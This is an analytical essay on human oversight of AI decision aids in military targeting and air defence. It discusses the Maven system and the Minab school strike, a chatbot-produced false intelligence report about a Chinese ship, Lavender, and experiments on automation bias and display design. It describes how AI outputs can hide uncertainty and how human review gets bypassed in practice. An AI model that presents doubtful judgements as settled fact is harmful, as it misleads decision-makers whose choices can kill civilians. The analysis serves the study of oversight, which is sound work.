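Time pressure is likely to be a serious problem. If an operator needs 2 seconds to judge how one reading bears on one hypothesis, comparing twelve readings with three possible identities takes 72 seconds. The example contact takes 160 seconds to cover 40 kilometres, so the operator could thoroughly examine it and perhaps one other like it, but not a third. The captain of Vincennes had less than a minute for his final decision while also dealing with gunboats.

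A designer can save the operator time by showing only the reading that counts most strongly against the leading identity. For the example contact, that would be its position on a civil air route, which an operator could read in a couple of seconds. This would be a useful prompt to consider an airliner, but the software would again select what the operator sees. It could not have selected the clue that Riley noticed unless somebody had already thought to measure it.

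## Approval queues and written assessments

An approval queue is a list of machine-nominated objects that a person accepts or rejects one at a time. The example contact would appear as a line reading "hostile fighter", perhaps between the lines for a missile battery and a radar station, with one button to approve it and another to reject it. As in management by consent, if the operator does nothing, the line stays on the list and nobody fires.

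A written assessment merges many uncertain classifications into one fluent account, now often written by a language model. It might read, "A hostile fighter left the coast at 04:10 and is closing on the task group to attack with anti-ship missiles." That sentence contains separate judgements about what the aircraft is, where it came from, what it carries and what its pilot intends. If the reader does nothing, the text stays in circulation and somebody else may act on it.

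In an approval queue, the software determines which objects appear and in what order, and the operator approves or rejects each one. The reader of a written assessment can ask anything, but it is hard to know what to ask because the prose does not separate the individual judgements.

### How the doubt disappears

Some information about the software's uncertainty is lost before the operator sees the list. Suppose the software nominates every contact that scores above 0.5, and the nominated contacts' scores average 0.8. If the scores are well calibrated, about 200 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the operator cannot tell which.

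Software also hides uncertainty when it merges sources. A target's record may combine a satellite image from last week, an intercepted call from last year and a note about the building's function entered ten years ago. The merged record has one label, and if it doesn't show the date of each source, the operator has no reason to trust the old note less than the new image.

Prose can hide the way that small doubts add up. Suppose an assessment that a ship is carrying parts for a weapon depends on four judgements: that this is the ship named in the documents (90 per cent likely), that the translation of its manifest is right (80 per cent), that a vague cargo description refers to a particular machine (80 per cent), and that the machine is for weapons and not for ordinary industry (70 per cent). If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

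0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40.

Each judgement is probably right, so a writer could state each one as fact without feeling careless. But the chain as a whole more likely than not contains a mistake.

### Seven minutes each

When reviewers must work quickly, they have no chance to recover what the list left out. Suppose software nominates 1,000 items a day, and ten reviewers share them over a 12-hour shift. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or at most 7.2 minutes per item if they take no time for meals or discussion. If two people must look at every item, each has at most 3.6 minutes for it.

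| Time for one check | Items ten reviewers can check in 12 hours | Reviewers needed for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 21,600 | 1 |
| 7.2 minutes | 1,000 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 240 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 60 | 167 |

Reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. They could glance at each of the 1,000 items for two minutes and still have 5,200 minutes left, enough for 173 half-hour checks. But if ten items are wrong and reviewers can't spot them at a glance, 173 checks chosen at random will reach only one or two of them. To do better, reviewers need some sign of which items to check closely, and the screen no longer shows the scores and dates that could have provided it.

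An unapproved item does no harm, but this default protects less than it seems to, because a reviewer can skip a check without anyone noticing, while a commander waiting for targets will notice a backlog.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military used software of this kind, the Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, makes it. A few official statements describe what it does, and press reports add detail but are inconsistent in places.

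*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) collects the main official statements. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with one. A commander can identify a target on the screen, then click to choose how to attack it. Stanley said that Maven also works out which friendly unit is best placed to strike, and proposes weapons and directions of attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI tools let his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Cooper also said that people kept the final say over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

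Stanley describes Maven as recommending how to attack as well as showing what is there, which makes it partly a command display. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it can also suggest targets, and that planners click, drag and drop to do work that used to take hours or days. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* adds that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

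The reports differ most over the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which became part of Maven in late 2024. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps the other parts of Maven work together, and says that it does not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

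Loose wording may explain part of this. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a writer who treats Maven and Claude as one system could easily credit Claude with all of them. Defense One also points out that Maven could fuse data and assess damage before language models existed, which makes its narrower description of Claude's job more plausible. None of the official statements settles the matter. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over the company's refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Klare reports.)

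A summary of documents is a written assessment, and a ranked list of targets works much like an approval queue. A planner who received both for the same site might take the summary as confirming the ranking, even if both came from a single old record. These accounts describe what a planner can click on, but not whether the screen shows a score, the age of the evidence or an analyst's disagreement. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, finds it unclear how much human oversight the AI functions had in Iran.

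### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to nearly 200, including at least 120 children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US database for developing targets still listed it as a naval facility. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the entry.

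There were later chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and could ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Albergotti writes that without the comparison, a reviewer had little reason to doubt that the place was military. The Decoder describes a further, optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. It is not known whether Central Command used it.

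The first reports blamed people rather than AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build the target lists, and he argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an ordinary internet search turned up the school. A system that runs such a search might have avoided the mistake, but we can't infer from this that anyone had set Maven up to run one.

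Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a fuller account that Bloomberg published in September, from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Some Central Command staff had relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify old or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists that once took hours had taken minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

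The two sets of reports conflict less than their headlines do. Some people left the record out of date, and if the officials Bloomberg cited are right, others then took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. That is an omission error, like those of Skitka's students who trusted a silent aid over their gauges. The students may have had better grounds for their trust, because their aid announced most events, so its silence was some evidence that nothing had happened. If Maven did not check for stale records at all, it would have given no warning whether a record was current or ten years old, so the lack of one was no evidence that the record was sound.

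We don't know whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it, or only displayed an entry that people had put on the list years before. Albergotti thinks the site probably came from a list compiled over decades. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that Bloomberg reported a recommendation from Maven, while The New Indian Express says only that the available reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Both could be right, since a system can recommend a target without deciding to attack it. On 23 October, when the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is correct, we don't know what that person could see before approving the strike.

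A low error rate would not have prevented it either. About 1,000 targets were struck that day, so even a list that was 99.9 per cent correct would have included about one wrong target.

### The report about a Chinese ship

The other well-documented American case from the war involved a written intelligence report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes how the report circulated across the US military that spring. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

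The Tribune's *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation* relays CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake.

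One source called the report "entirely false". All of CNN's sources for the episode were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) adds that it is not publicly known exactly how the analyst used AI or how the officials discovered the error.

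The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a document that was formatted like any other and that commanders treated as accurate. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer in a chat window would probably have asked where it came from, but in the usual format it looked as though an analyst had already checked its source.

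Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That description probably fits the analyst but fits the commanders less well, because nothing in CNN's account suggests that they knew a machine had identified the cargo. They were trusting a colleague's report, which is normally reasonable. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty behind their data, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

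The operation stopped because someone rechecked the underlying intelligence in time. The Patriot crews had seconds to decide, whereas a cargo ship can take hours or days to reach port. A delay to check its cargo was a minor problem compared with boarding a Chinese vessel by mistake.

### Routine approval

A reviewer who has approved the last 200 items has good reason to expect the next one to be fine, and may stop checking. The most disputed example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Keating cites a report in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, although it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. One of the magazine's anonymous intelligence sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

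The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. That requirement doesn't contradict the magazine's sources, who were describing what they did in practice. Whether the list came from "AI" or a "database" also makes little difference to the reviewer if approval works the same way.

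If the magazine's figures are right, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 mistakes, and one reviewer could approve it all in five and a half hours. Checking that the target is male would not distinguish a fighter from a male civilian, so the check would probably miss most of those mistakes.

More time helps only if the reviewer can tell a good proposal from a bad one. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in 40 French military aircrew with an average age of about 24. The aircrew wore virtual-reality headsets and flew a simulated fighter close to the ground for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a drone sent them an image with a statement about where a target was relative to a landmark, and they had ten seconds to mark the statement correct or incorrect.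 Half the statements were false.

After the first flight, 18 of the participants spent about 45 minutes at a computer judging 160 more statements, with feedback after each one. The other 22 went home. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Errors, first flight | Errors, second flight | Response time, first flight | Response time, second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
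| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

Half the statements were false, so guessing would produce 50 per cent errors. On the first flight, an approval from these aircrew therefore carried almost no information, even though they spent more than seven seconds on each answer. Training roughly halved their errors and made them faster. Both groups reported a similar fall in workload, so the trained group's sense of effort did not indicate how much they had improved.

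The result is encouraging for training, but the task was a spatial puzzle with a definite answer, and the images showed everything needed to solve it. The reviewers of the Minab target had no such image unless they asked for one. A real queue would also contain far fewer false proposals. If reviewers misjudged 25 per cent of both true and false proposals, and ten proposals in a queue of 1,000 were false, they would reject seven or eight of the false ones and about 248 of the true ones. Only 3 per cent of their rejections would be correct, and a commander could soon start overruling them.

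### Requests and repeated sources

The targeting process that Defense One describes begins with a commander's request for options, which gives the staff a reason to find evidence that fits the request. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says that militaries use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A reviewer who rejects an item is working against that purpose.

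Searching many sources makes it easy to find evidence that seems to support a suspicion. Suppose a planner suspects that a warehouse is a missile store, and software searches 100 sources, each with a 5 per cent chance of containing something suggestive about any ordinary warehouse. Even if the warehouse is ordinary, the software will find five such items on average, and a summary of them would look alarming. To judge those items, the reader needs to know that the other 95 sources contained nothing suggestive, but a person who asks a chatbot only what points to a missile store hasn't asked for that information.

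A queue or a summary can also count one source several times. Suppose one site in ten of a certain kind is military, and a report of military use is six times as likely for a military site as for a civilian one. One report raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 per cent. If two later documents repeat the report without adding evidence, the probability is still 40 per cent, but a reader who takes all three as independent will calculate odds of 24 to 1, or 96 per cent.

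The Patriot crews may have made the same mistake in 2003, when two batteries reported what a single source of interference could have produced. At Minab, if reviewers were comparing the site with its own existing record, each later review of the building could have made the old entry look better supported.

### Source dates, dissent and test items

A reviewer might have seen the Minab entry differently if the screen had read "naval facility, function last confirmed in 2012" (the year is invented). Dates also let reviewers check the entries with the oldest evidence first. In the earlier example, 173 half-hour checks on randomly chosen entries reached one or two of the ten wrong ones. If eight of the ten were among the 200 entries with the oldest evidence, 173 checks within that group would reach about seven.

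The date shown has to be the date of the evidence, though. A "last reviewed" field would have made the Minab entry look current, because people had reviewed it several times. In a written assessment, each claim needs its own date and source, because a list of references at the end does not show which sentence is based on a single old intercept.

A display that showed dissent would have put the analyst's 2019 remark beside the entry it contradicted. This is the most direct remedy for what went wrong at Minab, but it can fail in the same way as alarms. If 300 of 1,000 entries carry somebody's doubt, reviewers will learn to scroll past the doubts. A stricter rule would hold back any entry with an objection until a named person had answered it. That would slow the queue, and a commander under pressure might prefer a display without objections. In a written assessment, the writer could keep the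 best alternative reading ("the description also fits an ordinary industrial pump") and the evidence for it.

Seeded test items are false entries that a supervisor adds to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport screening software does something similar when it adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag. Seeding lets supervisors measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes when real ones are too rare to show this. A reviewer who handles 100 items a day, one of them wrong, sees only 20 mistakes in 20 working days, and nobody may ever learn which items were wrong. Five seeded items a day provide 100 known mistakes over the same period. If the reviewer catches 60 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Seeding also makes mistakes common enough that looking for them seems worthwhile.

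Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble real mistakes. A reviewer who catches a hospital labelled "tank" may still approve a school as a target if its ten-year-old record looks plausible. Somebody must also remove every planted error that a reviewer approves, because it could kill people if it reached a strike plan.

US Central Command has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and extending its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Zee News cites a source who claims that Palantir's new functions, which re-examine the intelligence behind a target, have already found some anomalies. Such checks are most useful when they draw on data outside the target database. The Decoder mentions comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would not carry over an old military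 label from the database.

An automatic check could also make reviewers less careful. Suppose 1,000 entries include ten wrong ones, and the check flags half of those and 5 per cent of the correct entries. Ten reviewers could spend half an hour on each of the roughly 55 flagged entries and still have most of the day left. They would find five mistakes that they might otherwise have missed. Five more would remain among the 945 unflagged entries, and reviewers who expected the software to catch stale records would have little reason to open them.

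## Asking the operator first and changing the display by case

Besides choosing what to show, a designer has to decide when to show it and whether every contact gets the same treatment. The label "hostile fighter, 55 per cent" could reach the operator in any of four sequences:

| Sequence | What happens with the example contact | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine first | The label appears with the track | The label remains as a suggestion |
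| Operator first | The operator enters an identity, then the label appears | The label stays hidden |
| On request | The label appears when the operator presses a button | The label stays hidden |
| Withheld when uncertain | No label appears, because 0.55 is below the cut-off | The contact stays unlabelled |

The system does not fire in any of these designs, but they affect the operator's judgement differently. Operators who see the label first can become anchored to it. Those who answer first commit themselves to a view and may then be slow to give it up. Because asking for a label takes a little effort, operators will do it only if they think they need help. Operators can also infer something from a missing label, because the software omits it only for certain contacts.

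### Who answers first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the first two sequences in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those that scored at least 60 per cent. Eleven radiologists saw these results with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the results and could revise.

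The final diagnoses agreed with the AI on 91 per cent of findings when its output came first and 89 per cent when it came second. This gap understates the effect because the AI flagged only 11 per cent of findings, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with it 89 per cent of the time. Radiologists marked 71 per cent of the flagged findings as present when the AI's output came first and 65 per cent when it came second.

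The triangle seems to have caused much of this. Radiologists who saw the AI first marked 48 per cent of the findings scoring just above the cut-off and 20 per cent of those just below it. Those who answered first marked 40 and 25 per cent.

Anchoring helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. On the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute, seeing the AI first went with higher accuracy when the AI was right (96 per cent, compared with 94) and lower accuracy when it was wrong (62 per cent, compared with 66). If all errors are equally bad, and r is the share of cases in which the AI is right, showing its answer first is better when

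2r > 4(1 − r),

or when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. By that rule, the operator should answer first for contacts like the example, where the label is right 55 per cent of the time, and the label should come first for the contact with a score of 0.97. The two-thirds is a rough figure, since it depends on small differences between two small groups.

The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5 per cent of those the AI disagreed with. They also rated its advice as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate overall (94 per cent, compared with their 90), so they probably rejected a lot of correct advice. Answering first did not measurably slow them down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

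Asking the operator first produces two separate judgements, an advantage largely left unused in this experiment. Suppose there are two possible identities, the operator is right 70 per cent of the time, the software is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the software is right only 63 per cent of the time, so it is worth sending another transponder challenge or getting a second opinion. If the operator has already seen the label, agreement is weaker evidence, because the operator may simply have followed it. A display could send disagreements to a colleague automatically, instead of relying on the operator to reconsider.

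People may hold more firmly to a first answer when they are surer of it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had students solve visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, students who had rated their confidence at 1 out of 5 adopted its answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for those who had rated it at 5. The researchers chose this exploratory analysis after the experiment, and it covered 27 participants and 206 trials, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

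Sticking with a confident answer makes sense only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Before they saw the AI's answers, these students got 37 per cent of the puzzles right, yet their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5. An operator who is wrongly certain that a contact is an airliner may be hard to persuade, even with a correct label.

### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once. One forcing design showed the suggestion only after participants had given their own answer, another when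 they pressed a button, and the third after a 30-second wait.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not make them significantly more accurate overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if its suggestion appeared at once and 67 per cent of the time with the forcing designs. This reduced use of good advice cancelled most of the benefit. The forcing designs could still be worthwhile in air defence if following a wrong "hostile" label is much worse than ignoring a correct one.

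The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting or asking. In air defence, the choice may depend on the time available, because a 30-second wait uses nearly a fifth of the 160 seconds that the example contact takes to arrive. It is also six times as long as the operator had in the earlier missile example.

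Showing the label only on request takes almost no time, and it avoids giving operators unwanted advice, which they sometimes resist because it contradicts them. But it depends on operators knowing when they need help, and someone who is sure the contact is an airliner has no reason to request it.

People may also resent the extra effort. Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among participants who enjoy demanding thinking, the forcing designs cut the rate of following wrong advice from 77 to 57 per cent, but they trusted and liked these designs less than the ordinary ones. Among the other participants, the rate fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A crew that dislikes answering first can get around the rule by entering "unknown" for every contact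 to make the label appear.

Other attempts to improve how people use AI advice have also had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The changes researchers tried, which were not limited to timing, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used a sequence of steps, which lets researchers see whether advice changes an answer. Their findings may not carry over to an ordinary display that shows the label at once.

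### When the software withholds its answer

With a cut-off of 0.60, the display would show no label for the example contact, so the operator would judge it without an anchor. But the operator needs to know why the label is missing.

Suppose the software in the earlier two-level alarm withheld its answer on the 49 "possible" hostiles and the display didn't mark them. They would look the same as the contacts with no signal, and the operator would see 981 identical contacts, 6 of them hostile. If the display marked the 49 "answer withheld", the operator could start with those, which include five of the six hostile contacts.

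*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2021) tested what to tell people when a model defers to them. People performed significantly better when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction. The message may have prompted them to take more care, and they could not anchor on a prediction they had not seen.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that, in a clinical task, withholding doubtful predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate ones did to clinicians' treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, which in air defence would mean missing more attackers.

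The two results may differ because a missing answer looked different in each experiment. Bondi's model either showed its whole answer or withheld it. The clinical AI made several predictions about each case and could withhold some of them, so a blank beside other predictions may have looked like a "no". If so, a message such as "answer withheld: fighter and airliner both fit" should be safer than a blank, but neither experiment tested this.

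### Sending people the doubtful cases

A display can also change with the ambiguity of the contact or with the operator's workload. In the first case, the software labels clear contacts and leaves doubtful ones to the operator. In the second, it takes on more of the work, or shows less detail, when the operator is busy.

Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, tested switching by ambiguity for the US Army. Their 24 participants, from schools and universities in northern Virginia, had about a minute to identify each simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Four clues, including altitude and a friend-or-foe reply, were each right 60 per cent of the time, and the computer used them all. It did not use a fifth clue, the side of the screen on which the aircraft appeared, which was right 76 per cent of the time. Participants had to learn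 that clue's value for themselves.

Each participant used three displays. The manual display marked every aircraft "unknown". The override display labelled every aircraft, choosing at random when the four clues were tied, and let the participant reverse any label. The screening display labelled an aircraft only when at least three of the four clues agreed and marked the rest "unknown" for the participant to judge.

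The researchers compared the displays on the tied aircraft, for which the best policy was to follow the fifth clue. The table shows how often participants did so.

| Aircraft on screen | Manual | Override | Screening | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 50.0% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 50.0% |

At low load, a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds, and the choice of display made no significant difference. At high load, one appeared every 4 seconds, and participants kept their full advantage over the computer only when it directed them to the aircraft that needed help. About 35 per cent of aircraft had tied clues, so at high load the screening display gave participants one to judge roughly every 12 seconds, close to the pace at low load. With the override display, they had to find the tied aircraft among labels that all looked equally certain.

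At high load, screening was clearly better than the manual display, but its advantage over the override display was only suggestive (p = 0.07). The benefit was also smaller than it appears in the table, because the fifth clue was sometimes wrong. Based on the percentages for high load, participants identified about 61 per cent of the tied aircraft correctly with screening, 58 per cent with override and 56 per cent with the manual display. Chinnis and colleagues describe the work as a pilot experiment. Participants were not trained crews, they learned at once whether each decision was right, and shooting down a friendly aircraft counted the same as missing a hostile one.

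Under screening, the machine chooses which aircraft the operator judges. The override display gave participants more formal freedom, because they could start with any aircraft without direction from the computer, but with fifteen aircraft on the screen they had little time to use it. Screening therefore seems to have increased their practical initiative over the tied aircraft, but it gave them less reason to question the others.

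Some of the computer's other labels did need questioning. For about one aircraft in five, the computer's clues were split three to one and the fifth clue supported the minority. The computer's label was right for only 42 per cent of these aircraft, while someone following the fifth clue would have been right for 58 per cent. The screening display presented these labels as settled because the computer did not have the fifth clue. The published comparison covers only the tied aircraft, so it does not show how often participants caught these mistakes.

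A real system can have the same weakness. The Tornado fitted Patriot's criteria for a missile, so a screening rule based on those criteria might well have treated it as a clear case. A partial remedy is to also send the operator a random sample of clear contacts. In the high-load condition, adding one in ten of the clear contacts would have given participants an aircraft to judge about every 10 seconds instead of every 12.

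### Switching by rule and by workload

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose a switching rule for wars in which AI might find thousands of possible targets in a short time. Their controller assigns each target minimum, moderate or maximum human involvement, based on the AI's confidence in the target and the risk the commander accepts, set on a dial. Maximum involvement means a person verifies the AI's output at every stage. At the minimum, AI handles every stage except the final check and authorisation, which always require a person.

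The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. A confidence of 66 out of 100 might count as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 as half "low" and half "moderate". Four rules, one for each combination, then apply with equal weight, and the controller averages their results. Averaging smooths the effect of small input changes, but the last step still sorts targets into three levels, so two nearly identical targets can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

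Unlike the fixed screening rule, this one can give the same target less scrutiny when the commander turns up the dial. That may be right when troops are about to be overrun and delay would be worse than a mistaken strike. But the controller's two inputs, like a single label with its confidence, do not show what the target might be if the label is wrong. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that likely harm to civilians and friendly forces could also be an input, which would help. They have not tested the design, and its value depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated.

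Recent Army work has tested automation that adjusts to the operator's workload, though not in targeting. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once in a simple simulator, including tracking a target and answering radio calls. When the estimated workload became too high or too low, the system either changed which tasks it handled or suggested the change and let the pilot decide, depending on the session. The display either explained what the automation was doing and why, or gave little information.

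Pilots kept a better understanding of the situation and trusted the automation more when they controlled the handoff. The fuller display increased workload, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The best overall results came from voluntary handoffs with the sparse display, and the worst from forced handoffs with the fuller one.

This supports asking operators before changing what they have to do, at least when there is time. Answering the request is a small task, and the request may come when the operator is already overloaded. Switching was also easier in the simulator than it would be aboard a ship, because the system had access to the scenario and could project workload five seconds ahead.

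Another danger is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about what the system is doing. Suppose a display withholds doubtful labels on a quiet watch but shows the top label for every contact when the operator is busy. The example contact could have no label at 02:00 and be labeled "hostile fighter" at 02:05 with the same scores. An operator who had learned that labels appear only when the software is confident would take the label as new evidence. The order to ready the launchers near Karbala in 2003 seems to have come from mode confusion.

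Showing the current mode beside each label would help, and a one-word indicator should add less workload than the full explanations in Vogl's experiment. If the display changes mode at ten contacts and the number keeps moving between nine and eleven, it will switch back and forth repeatedly. Switching at twelve and returning at eight would prevent that. A safer design would keep the meaning of each label the same in every mode and change only how many contacts it gives the operator to judge.

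## Does more operator initiative lead to better decisions?

The argument for giving operators more initiative has four premises:

1. Operators sometimes know something relevant that the machine does not.
2. The display lets them recognise those cases.
3. They have the time and authority to act.
4. Their interventions correct more errors than they add.

If any of these conditions is not met, extra initiative will not improve decisions, and it may worsen those of an operator who has plenty of time but poor judgement.

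### Knowing better and knowing when

The first premise is the easiest to support. Participants in the air-defence experiment by Chinnis and colleagues had a clue that the computer lacked, and Riley seems to have noticed something about the Silkworm missile that no instrument measured. Once designers learn of such a clue, they can add it to the software. This works for anything a sensor can record regularly, but less well for a telephone call from a neighbouring ship or a disguise that the enemy first used that morning.

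Operators and commanders may also know reasons for or against a strike that don't depend on what the target is. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, imagines a senior enemy commander who has been correctly identified and would be lawful to attack. He is also in secret ceasefire talks, which the strike would almost certainly end. A more accurate classifier would not settle whether to strike him, which is a reason to leave people initiative over the decision even if they accept every label.

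Operators don't have to be more accurate than the machine overall. They only need to be right in some of the cases where it is wrong, and to know which cases those are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people did two tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
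|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews, and people who always chose correctly between the two answers would have reached those figures. They came fairly close with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Luck may also be part of the explanation, because a review is either fake or genuine, so 55 per cent accuracy is close to guessing. No display can help people recognise which of their guesses are right.

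The second premise is therefore harder to satisfy than the first. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes people's reliance on a system as depending on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A well-calibrated score helps operators estimate the system's accuracy. They can improve their estimate of their own accuracy only by finding out later which contacts were hostile, and in war they often never do.

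Software that generates objections to its own recommendations might also help. The War on the Rocks commentary proposes an AI "red team" that would test each proposed target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A red team built on the same data as the classifier could also limit what the commander considers, because it would raise only objections based on that data.

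The third premise is false for some missile attacks, which leave the operator a few seconds or no time to decide. In slower operations, the time available is partly a choice. The commentary's figure of about 86 seconds per decision, based on 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, is the average interval between strikes. Several teams can review targets at once, and ten teams would have more than 14 minutes for each target. Planners may also have studied a fixed building for months, and they can often postpone a strike on it.

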